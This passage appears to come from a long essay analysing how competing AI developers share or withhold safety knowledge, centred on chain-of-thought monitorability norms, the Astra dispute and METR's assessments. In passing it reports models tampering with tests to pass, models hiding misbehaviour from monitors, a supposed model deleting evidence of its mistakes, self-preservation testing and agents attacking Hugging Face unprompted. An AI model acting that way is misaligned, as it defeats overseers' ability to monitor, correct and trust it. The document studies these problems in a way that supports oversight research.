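The engineers sometimes misjudged a trade. For several years, one firm was the only minimill able to roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. Its production staff then explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

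Quanex didn't trade know-how at all. It told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some minimill managers disagreed, and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal. In pilot interviews in other industries, von Hippel and his students found that trading was widespread among aerospace firms and rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts. Top managers at the minimills usually knew about the trading and approved, but engineers in some other industries kept it partly hidden, much like the communities Wenger called bootlegged.

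Von Hippel had to rely on what the managers told him their firms traded. He trusted the pattern because people at ten firms independently gave him detailed and very similar accounts.

### When trading pays both firms

Von Hippel explains why a firm would put up with this by treating each exchange as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A firm makes a profit of R from using a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and an extra ΔR if it keeps its own piece from that partner. Both firms therefore start with R + ΔR, and the exchange can end in four ways. The table gives a firm's profit in each case, first as von Hippel states it and then for two invented sets of numbers.

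| Outcome for one firm | Profit | R = 10, ΔR = 4 | R = 10, ΔR = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives know-how and gives none | 2R + ΔR | 24 | 35 |
| Both firms share | 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Neither firm shares | R + ΔR | 14 | 25 |
| It gives know-how and receives none | R | 10 | 10 |

When ΔR is 4, two firms that share make 20 each, and two that don't make 14 each. In a single exchange, a firm has a reason to cheat, because it can make 24 by taking its partner's know-how and giving nothing back. But engineers call each other repeatedly. A firm that cheats gains 4 once, and if its partner then stops sharing, it loses 6 on every later exchange. When ΔR is 15, two firms that share still make 20 each, but they would make 25 each by not sharing, so each firm loses 5 every time they trade. In general, trading can pay both firms only if R is greater than ΔR.

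Von Hippel does not calculate how much repetition the arrangement needs, but it follows from his numbers. If a cheated partner never trades again, cheating brings no net gain as long as the chance of a further exchange is at least ΔR divided by R. That minimum is 40 per cent when ΔR is 4 and 90 per cent when ΔR is 9. So if two people could lose touch at any time, because one changes jobs or an employer forbids contact, they can safely trade only know-how that gives little advantage.

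ΔR can also change while the know-how stays the same. Aerospace engineers said that they exchanged most know-how freely until a competition for an important government contract approached, then stopped until somebody had won. Von Hippel's explanation is that a competent rival could normally work out the same know-how for itself, but not before the bids were due. AI developers compete over leads of a few months, so they may always be in the position that aerospace firms are in just before a bid.

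### Whom do engineers refuse?

Stephan Schrader's working paper *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990), published as a journal article in 1991, tested these ideas on a larger sample from the same industry and from specialty steel. He sent questionnaires to 477 technical managers and got 294 usable replies. In the previous year, 85 per cent of the respondents had received a request for technical information from someone at another firm, and 83 per cent had provided some. He asked half of the managers to describe the last request they had granted and the other half the last one they had refused, so he could compare real decisions instead of asking managers to explain them.

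The managers were less likely to help a direct competitor, and less likely to share information that mattered to their own firm or that the caller couldn't easily get elsewhere. They were more likely to help someone who knew a lot and might return the favour. Even so, about 29 per cent of the granted requests probably came from competing firms. Managers also seemed more willing to share information about matters on which steel firms did not compete, including maintenance and compliance with environmental and safety regulations. This result is weaker than the others because it was statistically significant only after Schrader estimated some missing answers. His data also do not separate safety from the other matters in this group.

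Friendship did not significantly affect whether a manager granted a request, though Schrader thought it might influence whom people asked in the first place. By contrast, Isabelle Bouty, who interviewed industrial researchers in France for a 2000 study in the *Academy of Management Journal*, found that they considered how well they knew and trusted the person asking, as well as whether their employers competed. The two findings may reflect different kinds of knowledge. A steel manager can usually judge the value of a tip about lubricating a rolling mill, whereas a researcher who describes an unfinished idea has to rely on the listener's discretion.

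In interviews, Schrader also found a norm that someone who received information from another firm should not pass it on to a third, but could say who had it. News of uncooperative behaviour travelled fast, so a person who cheated one contact risked losing several. Accomplished French chefs also enforce unwritten norms to protect their recipes, which the law protects poorly, according to a 2008 study by Emmanuelle Fauchart and von Hippel whose abstract appears in the *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*. Peer sanctions can evidently work between competitors, but in both trades the norm protected the firm or chef who owned the knowledge. An employer has no such reason to support a safety norm that costs it money.

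### Three kinds of safety knowledge

The steel studies suggest that AI developers will tolerate the exchange of some safety knowledge and try to stop the rest. Tests for dangerous behaviour, such as simulated office tasks that show whether a model will sabotage its user's work, are about the easiest thing to share. Every developer needs them, and a developer loses few customers when a rival uses a good one. It may even gain, because an accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. Von Hippel gives the example of rival chemical companies exchanging what they knew about the hazards of dioxin, which was worth more when it spread. In his model, ΔR, the extra profit from being the only firm with the know-how, would then be zero or negative.

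Developers have reasons to keep some tests off the internet and share them only with a few trusted people. A test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon may contain part of the recipe. A test of whether a model can do AI research also gives engineers a target to train towards. Any test that anybody can download may end up in the next model's training data, after which a good score means little.

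A training method that also improves the product is much harder to share. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train an AI system using people's judgements about which of two behaviours they preferred. They were trying to solve the safety problem of giving a system a goal that nobody can write down exactly. Five years later, OpenAI used a later version of the method to make ChatGPT pleasant and useful to talk to. A company that discovered something as valuable today would know its commercial value. If R is 10 and ΔR is 15, its managers will want to keep the method secret, however much the researchers would like to discuss it.

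Von Hippel's model leaves out the harm a company may suffer by disclosing an embarrassing incident. Suppose a developer finds that one of its models has been deleting evidence of its own mistakes. Other developers would benefit from knowing how this happened, and the company gains no competitive advantage from being the only one to know, so ΔR is about zero and the model predicts that it will share. But if it discloses the incident, it may lose customers or face a lawsuit or an investigation. If c is the resulting loss, two companies that tell each other about their incidents each make 2R − c, and sharing is more profitable only if R is greater than ΔR + c. With R at 10, ΔR at zero and c at 12, each company makes 8 by sharing and 10 by keeping quiet, so both will keep quiet. A reporting channel that conceals which company had the incident would help by reducing c.

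### What developers have shared

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the testers looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and abilities that could undermine safety testing and oversight. Anthropic said it hoped to help establish best practices for such tests.

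None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), but the testers found faults in both companies' models. In Anthropic's simulations, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

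Anthropic and OpenAI could share test results without explaining how they trained their models, because each ran its own tests on models that any paying customer could already use. Publishing together also reduced the embarrassment, since readers could learn about faults in both companies' models on the same day. Their commercial relationship was less friendly. Earlier that month, *Wired* had reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but had promised to keep access open for safety evaluations.

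OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind, but neither company appears to have published a second round, and both have since replaced the models they tested. Researchers have continued to compare rival companies' models without needing a formal agreement. In a study described by Anthropic, participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The researchers were looking for gaps and contradictions in the documents that set out how a model should behave, which every developer has to write. This looks more like a shared practice than the 2025 exercise does, because people from two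 companies did the work together.

Developers have also given an outside evaluator confidential information that they might not have given each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside the companies might escape their control. METR could compare what it learned about all four, but each company decided which of its information the public, and therefore its competitors, could read. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

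The companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which its members share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, attempts to misuse the models, and capabilities that could endanger the public. Rivals have a common interest in all three. For example, a phrase that makes one company's model explain how to build a weapon may well work on the others. But the agreement is between companies, so a researcher can't simply decide to use it, as a minimill engineer could decide to pick up the phone. Because most of the exchange is confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

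### Agreeing to keep a secret

Two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to withhold some information about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026, they announced that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

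They did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They withheld these details because the weaknesses are mathematical, so no single company can patch them, and a published method would help attackers before everyone else had time to switch. In the statement, they argue that testing models this way is worthwhile because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

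Von Hippel's model explains why rivals could make this announcement together. Once both companies had found weaknesses of this kind, neither had much of a lead to protect, and both rely on the cryptography that attackers would break. But the model leaves out the harm that sharing could do to other people, which was the main reason for secrecy here. The statement doesn't show whether the two research teams exchanged technical details, and so learned something from one another, or only agreed on what to tell the public. An agreement of that kind would coordinate the companies' policy, which could be useful without adding anything to a community of practice.

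### From open papers to guarded ones

Publishing know-how is more generous than trading it, because a published paper helps every competitor, even those who publish nothing, while a minimill engineer could choose whom to help. Von Hippel compares his minimills with the nineteenth-century ironmakers of Cleveland, England, who revealed the height and temperature of their furnaces at professional meetings and in print. The economic historian Robert Allen had called this collective invention and was puzzled that firms would do it. Von Hippel suspected that the ironmakers kept their best know-how for people who could help them in return, and published either the rest or know-how that had lost its value.

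AI companies have begun to hold back more of their research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, design, training data and computing power. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. A person close to the company said that the changes saved researchers from working on papers that DeepMind would later refuse to release, and that it still published hundreds a year.

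These rules apply to product research, but some of the cases in the article concern safety. Staff told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than GPT-4. One employee said the company had also held back a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to retaliate against OpenAI. The person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said its researchers first had to give the affected company a chance to fix them. If the employee is right, a company may suppress criticism of a rival that it could have published as part of a mutual exchange, like the one four months later in which OpenAI and Anthropic published many of each other's faults.

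A general method for looking inside a model will probably still be useful after a six-month publication delay, but a warning about a flaw in a current model may come after the company has replaced that model. Researchers can sometimes avoid the delay by describing the flaw to friends over lunch, but then only people with the right friends learn of it, which makes the field even more insular.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

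In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic withheld confidential details that it said could help other developers move faster. It had given the evaluator METR access to internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR was free to publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

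METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. This is better than saying nothing, because readers know roughly what is missing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers might have favoured a different one if they could have read it.

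The contrast with METR's spring report fits von Hippel's model. A company loses little when a rival learns how it guards against a misbehaving agent, but a rival that learns how it has doubled the speed of its research may be able to speed up its own. The comparison is rough, because METR's access in the autumn was unusually deep and Anthropic may have had more secrets to remove.

British MPs also asked for the missing evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November 2026, and on 4 December the company declined to provide the unredacted version. In the company's reply, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, said the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify,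 calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

The two reasons appeal to different people. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast has grounds to welcome a secret that slows other developers down, even if it also protects one company's lead. Outsiders cannot tell which reason carried more weight, because both lead to the same redactions. A more revealing test is whether the company shows the evidence to people who have no models of their own to improve. Anthropic did let METR see it, and in the cryptography case both companies took their findings to the government. Byrne (2026) replied to White the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that he understood the commercial considerations, but that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

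A confidential copy for MPs would not help a safety researcher at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, who is the kind of reader Anthropic wants to exclude. That researcher can learn from METR's methods and argue with its conclusions, but has to trust its reading of the evidence. The same problem would arise with any norm about how fast or how carefully a company should automate its research. Researchers can criticise a developer for breaking such a norm only if somebody can show them that it has, and the best evidence will often be what the developer most wants to keep from its competitors.

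## What happened when a shared norm became costly? The case of readable AI reasoning

One safety norm is that developers should not train models in ways that make a model's chain of thought a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Its monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, mainly from that text, what the model is doing or intends. Developers have supplied much of the evidence about this norm themselves, including evidence that they breached it.

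Researchers value readable reasoning because they cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal calculations. A model that works through a long task in ordinary language often writes down what it is about to do, even when it is about to cheat. Another AI system can read the text and alert a person. The text is incomplete and sometimes misleading, so researchers regard it as one safeguard among several. They also think it is easy to spoil, because if a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

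### From one company's advice to a shared norm

OpenAI stated the norm in March 2025. Its researchers had given a model unfinished programs and told it to make all the tests pass, and the model sometimes tampered with the tests instead of finishing the program. OpenAI reported that a monitor that could read the model's chain of thought (CoT) was very good at catching this. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that it did much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched, which was OpenAI's most advanced at the time. This gave some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than their monitoring tools.

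The researchers also found that training the chain of thought directly might improve performance for a while, but did not end the misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide it. They therefore advised against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". From the start, then, a company that followed the norm gave up a small, short-term gain in performance.

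Other people in the field took up the advice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the paper "a clear positive update on OpenAI" and gave the practice it warned against a name in the title of his post, *The Most Forbidden Technique*. In it, he also pointed readers to a summary on the Alignment Forum by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In Wenger's terms, OpenAI's researchers had claimed competence and their peers had accepted the claim.

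In July 2025 the norm gained supporters inside several rival companies, when Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. Six more worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and others came from METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The two lead authors, Korbak and Balesni, worked at the Institute and at Apollo, which fits the pattern of rivals meeting through intermediaries. But the three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so employees of competing developers also wrote together directly.

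Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in their system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not ask for any bans. They wrote that a developer considering a design without a readable chain of thought might decide against it, or might go ahead and record the decision in the system card. They also said a developer could accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a much better-behaved model, and warned that firm commitments might rule out better safety methods.

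These reservations are sensible for scientists who are unsure, but they made the norm hard to enforce. A company could consider monitorability, give some of it up, and still say it had followed the paper's recommendations. The authors also wrote as individuals, so no company had promised anything.

The developers' industry body later took a similar position. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warned that technical and commercial pressures could make models' reasoning unreadable. It recommended developing standards for measuring monitorability and making it one of the main considerations in development and release. For example, it suggested that a developer might forgo a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It added that other considerations might override its recommendations, which leaves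 open whether a company should give up a large gain to keep reasoning readable.

### Pressure, accidents and confessions

Researchers soon wanted to know who was complying. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the paper's authors, publicly complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they trained against the chain of thought, whereas OpenAI had said that it did not. Critics could do little about a company that kept quiet, because they could not tell whether it had broken the norm. But system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did start to discuss the subject, which Korbak welcomed in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

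Measurement also improved. OpenAI released some of its monitorability tests, along with code for computing a score, so that others could measure monitorability in the same way and follow how it changes. It held back tests that rely on private or restricted data. The release gave researchers at other companies a common tool for checking a standard they already shared.

In 2026 Anthropic reported that it had breached the norm through a technical error, which exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most powerful models, to the system that scored the model during training. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. Redwood Research's review, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, lists two previous incidents. A separate error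 had affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. The reviewers credited METR and Anthropic with clearing up the Opus 4 case.

Redwood Research estimated that somebody could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by checking 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. For the smaller error, which affected one sample in 10,000, the chance is only about 1 per cent. The reviewers thought that one person could have set up a process in a couple of weeks that caught most such mistakes before training. They admitted that they were speculating about what had happened inside the company.

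The reviewers also thought the damage was limited. Anthropic had not relied much on readable reasoning to argue that its model was safe, so guarding it had not been a top priority, and the affected models were not very dangerous. They worried more about what the error implied for later, more dangerous models, because a company that can't be sure its training went to plan can't trust its safety tests either. They thanked Anthropic for reporting as openly as it had. They also thanked Fabien Roger, whom the 2025 paper lists as an Anthropic employee, for feedback. If Roger still worked there, an Anthropic employee had helped outsiders improve a public criticism of the company.

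The same review praised OpenAI for apparently not grading its own models' reasoning. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made the same kind of mistake. A new automated system had searched its past training runs and found that some had accidentally graded the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards) listed GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models as affected. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading the chain of thought.

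OpenAI had shown Redwood Research a draft beforehand. When the reviewers complained that they could not evaluate key claims, OpenAI's staff added answers to their most important questions. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the faulty grader had scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at training tasks. That is less than Anthropic's 8 per cent, but the reviewers could not tell how much of the model's training the figure covered.

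OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the accident had done little harm. The affected graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly steady through the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the investigation had removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. But a very weak effect, repeated over an enormous amount of training, might still have changed something rare that the monitorability scores do not capture. Judging this would require knowing how much training OpenAI had done, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewers wrote that the case would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had picked its evidence selectively.

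The accidents and their reviews are the best evidence in this history that the community works. Two competing developers reported embarrassing errors that outsiders would probably never have discovered. People who knew the subject examined the errors in detail, credited the companies for their candour, and said exactly what each should have done. OpenAI improved its account because competent peers found it inadequate. Von Hippel's model, with embarrassment counted as a drawback of sharing, predicts that companies will keep such incidents to themselves, but these two disclosed them. The reviewers still depended heavily on the companies' cooperation, since Redwood Research had no way to make OpenAI provide a number it asked for.

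### The Astra dispute

Neither company had meant to break the norm, and both could fix the fault without giving up anything they wanted. In September 2026, the norm came into conflict with a developer's deliberate decision.

At the start of that month, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used a design in which part of the reasoning does not appear as readable text. Kahn (2026) explained in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the design was attractive because it needs less computing power for each request, at a time when businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models.

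Critics reacted within a day or two. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) cited the 2025 position paper against OpenAI and wrote that the company was about to cross a red line. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and now ran an AI standards non-profit, said that if the report was true, OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless".

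Wildeford had in mind an incident in July, when several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. OpenAI later said its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running at the time.

Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about its successors. They feared that OpenAI would make the technique respectable, and that other companies would copy it and take it further until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. On this view, the damage from a breach depends partly on how many others follow, so a community has good reason to object to the first breach even if it is mild.

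Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 41-author position paper. He replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the new design to keep the reasoning legible, and they criticised *The Information* for causing undue alarm. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder in any case, for "reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and promised to share more about the design later. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he also warned against a race towards models that cannot be monitored. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*, thought Pachocki had hurried to correct the story because rivals who believed it might start such a race.

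As Constantin observed, some of the people arguing about Astra had written the 2025 warning together. Kokotajlo, who answered Pachocki directly, had also helped to write it. They still shared a domain and a vocabulary, and Pachocki evidently felt that he owed his peers an answer. This is more than the theory predicts, and it happened because Pachocki, the executive responsible for OpenAI's research, had helped to write the norm.

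OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, anyway. Its system card reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

Whether this broke the norm depends on which version of the norm is meant. The position paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the result and weigh it in their decisions. OpenAI measured it and published the result, but outsiders cannot see how it weighed that result. Adler and Marcus defended a stricter rule, that a developer should not knowingly release a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Many researchers may have believed they had agreed to that rule, but the position paper's 41 authors had not written it down. However, Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, noted that models might be getting safer and harder to monitor at the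 same time, and the position paper had explicitly allowed for such a trade-off.

Astra's design may not have been the main cause either. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more intelligent. If so, avoiding one unpopular design would slow the decline but not stop it, and a company that wanted to keep its models as readable as they were in 2025 might have to hold back their abilities, a far greater sacrifice than anyone contemplated when the norm began.

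By the time that study appeared, the community had also lost some of its standing inside OpenAI, which had hired both of the position paper's lead authors and then dismissed them in October. Adler, Kokotajlo, Marcus and Wildeford all worked outside the developers, so they could comment freely on Astra but had no part in deciding on its release.

### Is there an agreed limit?

In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling when necessary but that "broader interventions are required". Mowshowitz takes this to include international coordination to enforce formal safety standards.

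Developers do not appear to have published any agreement that some designs are too hard to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes the danger and recommends common measures, but it sets no threshold. OpenAI's public tests help companies measure monitorability in the same way, without committing them to a particular score. Researchers can therefore measure a decline in monitorability, but they have no shared standard for how much is too much.

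Davies and Bearman (2026) found in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that even the measurements are hard to compare. They audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, using five indicators chosen from 21 candidates. They consulted about ten specialists, some at leading AI companies, to choose the indicators that would be most informative to outsiders and that developers could reasonably report. No developer reported all five, but each indicator was reported by at least one, so reporting any of them is feasible.

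| What Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose | What the three developers disclosed |
|---|---|
| Access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and relevant facts about the model's design | METR has seen raw chains of thought under agreed terms; Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said when they might share more |
| How easily a person can read the reasoning | All three report on this, with different definitions |
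| Whether the text matches the model's actual reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests; Google DeepMind does not do so systematically |
| How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | All three report results, on different tests |
| How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | All three report results, under different conditions |

Most of these figures come from the developers' private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without access to the raw text. Davies and Bearman therefore want someone with deeper access, such as an evaluator working inside each company, to repeat the audit. The documents they read also show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible, and Anthropic had raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.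 All three developers disclosed bad news publicly, as the position paper had recommended.

Davies and Bearman hoped that disclosure would make it embarrassing for a developer to let monitorability decline. Astra was a test of this. OpenAI's admission drew heavy criticism, including questions from US senator Chris Van Hollen, but the company had released the model knowing what the system card said. Davies and Bearman concluded that reputational pressure might not be enough.

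### When a peer sanction is too small

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows why the norm coped with the accidents and not with Astra. Let G be what a company gains by breaking the norm, p the chance that peers detect the breach, and S the cost to the company of the sanction they then impose, such as criticism or difficulty in hiring. The norm holds while

G < p × S.

A company that breaches the norm by accident gains only the effort it saved by not checking its training properly. Redwood Research put that at a couple of weeks' work, which we can count as G = 1. If peers have an even chance of learning about the breach, and their criticism does the company 10 units of harm, the expected loss, p × S, is 0.5 × 10 = 5. That is more than the 1 it saved, so the company does better to check.

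Now suppose that a new design makes a model much cheaper to run or much more capable, and let G be 100. The company itself discloses the loss of monitorability, so detection is certain and p is 1. The sanction is still 10, so the company gains far more than it loses and goes ahead. The numbers are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra's design was worth to the company. But because p cannot exceed 1, better detection cannot save the norm once G is larger than S. An audit like the one by Davies and Bearman can stop a company from getting away with a breach that gains it little. To prevent a very profitable breach, somebody would have to make the sanction heavier or the gain smaller.

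Peers learned of the accidents from the companies themselves, which complicates the choice of sanction. A company that finds such an error can confess and certainly be sanctioned, or keep quiet and be sanctioned only if somebody finds out. If peers punish a confession as severely as a cover-up, the company faces a certain sanction of 10 for confessing and an expected sanction of 5 for keeping quiet, so it will keep quiet. Peers therefore have to keep the sanction for confessing below 5. Redwood Research's habit of thanking companies before criticising them helps with this. Leniency would be a mistake, however, if it taught companies that they could break the norm on purpose as long as they admitted it.

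The model treats a company as a single person who adds up costs, and it leaves out conviction. Pachocki and his colleagues may want readable reasoning for its own sake, and OpenAI bears part of the damage when it cannot tell what its own agents are doing. Both make G smaller than the saving in computing power would suggest. Competition may make G larger, because a company that keeps to the norm alone may lose customers to a rival that does not.

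Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would help with this last problem, since each developer could see that the others were making the same sacrifice. That assurance may be enough if each developer prefers to keep its models readable as long as its rivals do the same. But if each would rather be the only one to use the more efficient design, learning that the others are holding back makes it more tempting to break the norm.

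People outside the community could make the sanction heavier. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that advances in capability must not reduce our ability to scrutinise AI systems, because models that nobody can monitor undermine accountability. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice already calls for AI developers to send the AI Office the kind of report that the position paper requested. A regulator that receives such a report can ask questions that a company finds harder to ignore than a blog post.

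Researchers themselves are better placed to reduce what a developer gains from breaking the norm, by making readable reasoning easier to maintain. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable made them easier to monitor in a range of settings, including models whose monitorability had already declined. It is not yet clear how well the improvement survives further training. If it does survive, a developer could keep more of its models' reasoning readable without giving up the efficiency it wants, and the community would have protected its norm through research rather than punishment.

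## Who decides who may take part, the researcher or the employer?

In Wenger's theory, anyone who takes part in a community of practice is a member, with or without their employer's approval. But researchers who want to know why a model has become harder to monitor need access to the model, which usually only its developer can grant. Tomek Korbak had worked on that question for OpenAI's Astra models before the company dismissed him, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. By dismissing a researcher, an employer can stop much of the participation that depends on access to its models.

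### What an employer controls

The employer's influence starts with hiring. Korbak had worked at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, Wang had led a team at the Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. The co-authorship data suggest that people with careers like these keep the field connected. A developer that hires one of them gains someone with contacts at rivals and evaluators, and a say in what that person may tell those contacts.

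The employer then decides which models a researcher can use and how much computing power their experiments get. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research, and five senators later wrote to ask whether it planned to keep the promise (U.S. Senate, 2024). Outsiders also depend on the company for access. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company gave METR and Redwood Research access for six days, and critics thought METR had too little time and access. The US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures.

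Confidentiality terms normally bind a researcher during and after employment, and they are broad because nobody can predict which details will matter. The steel engineers von Hippel studied judged for themselves, case by case, what they could tell a competitor, and their managers usually approved. A researcher at an AI developer makes the same kind of judgement, but the employer can overrule it afterwards under the contract.

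Developers also pay researchers partly in shares, which the researchers earn over several years. Those who leave early or are dismissed usually lose the shares they have not yet earned.

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set period. California law voids these clauses, with narrow exceptions, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot use them to stop a Californian employee from joining the other. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because engineers carried what they knew from firm to firm. English courts enforce clauses that are reasonable in length and scope. In April 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to clauses of up to a year, on full pay. The clauses did not stop these staff from seeing friends, but a year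 is a long time to be away from the work when new models overtake the best ones every few months.

The last means of control is dismissal. Employment in California is "at will" unless a contract provides otherwise, so a company can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as its real reason is not illegal.

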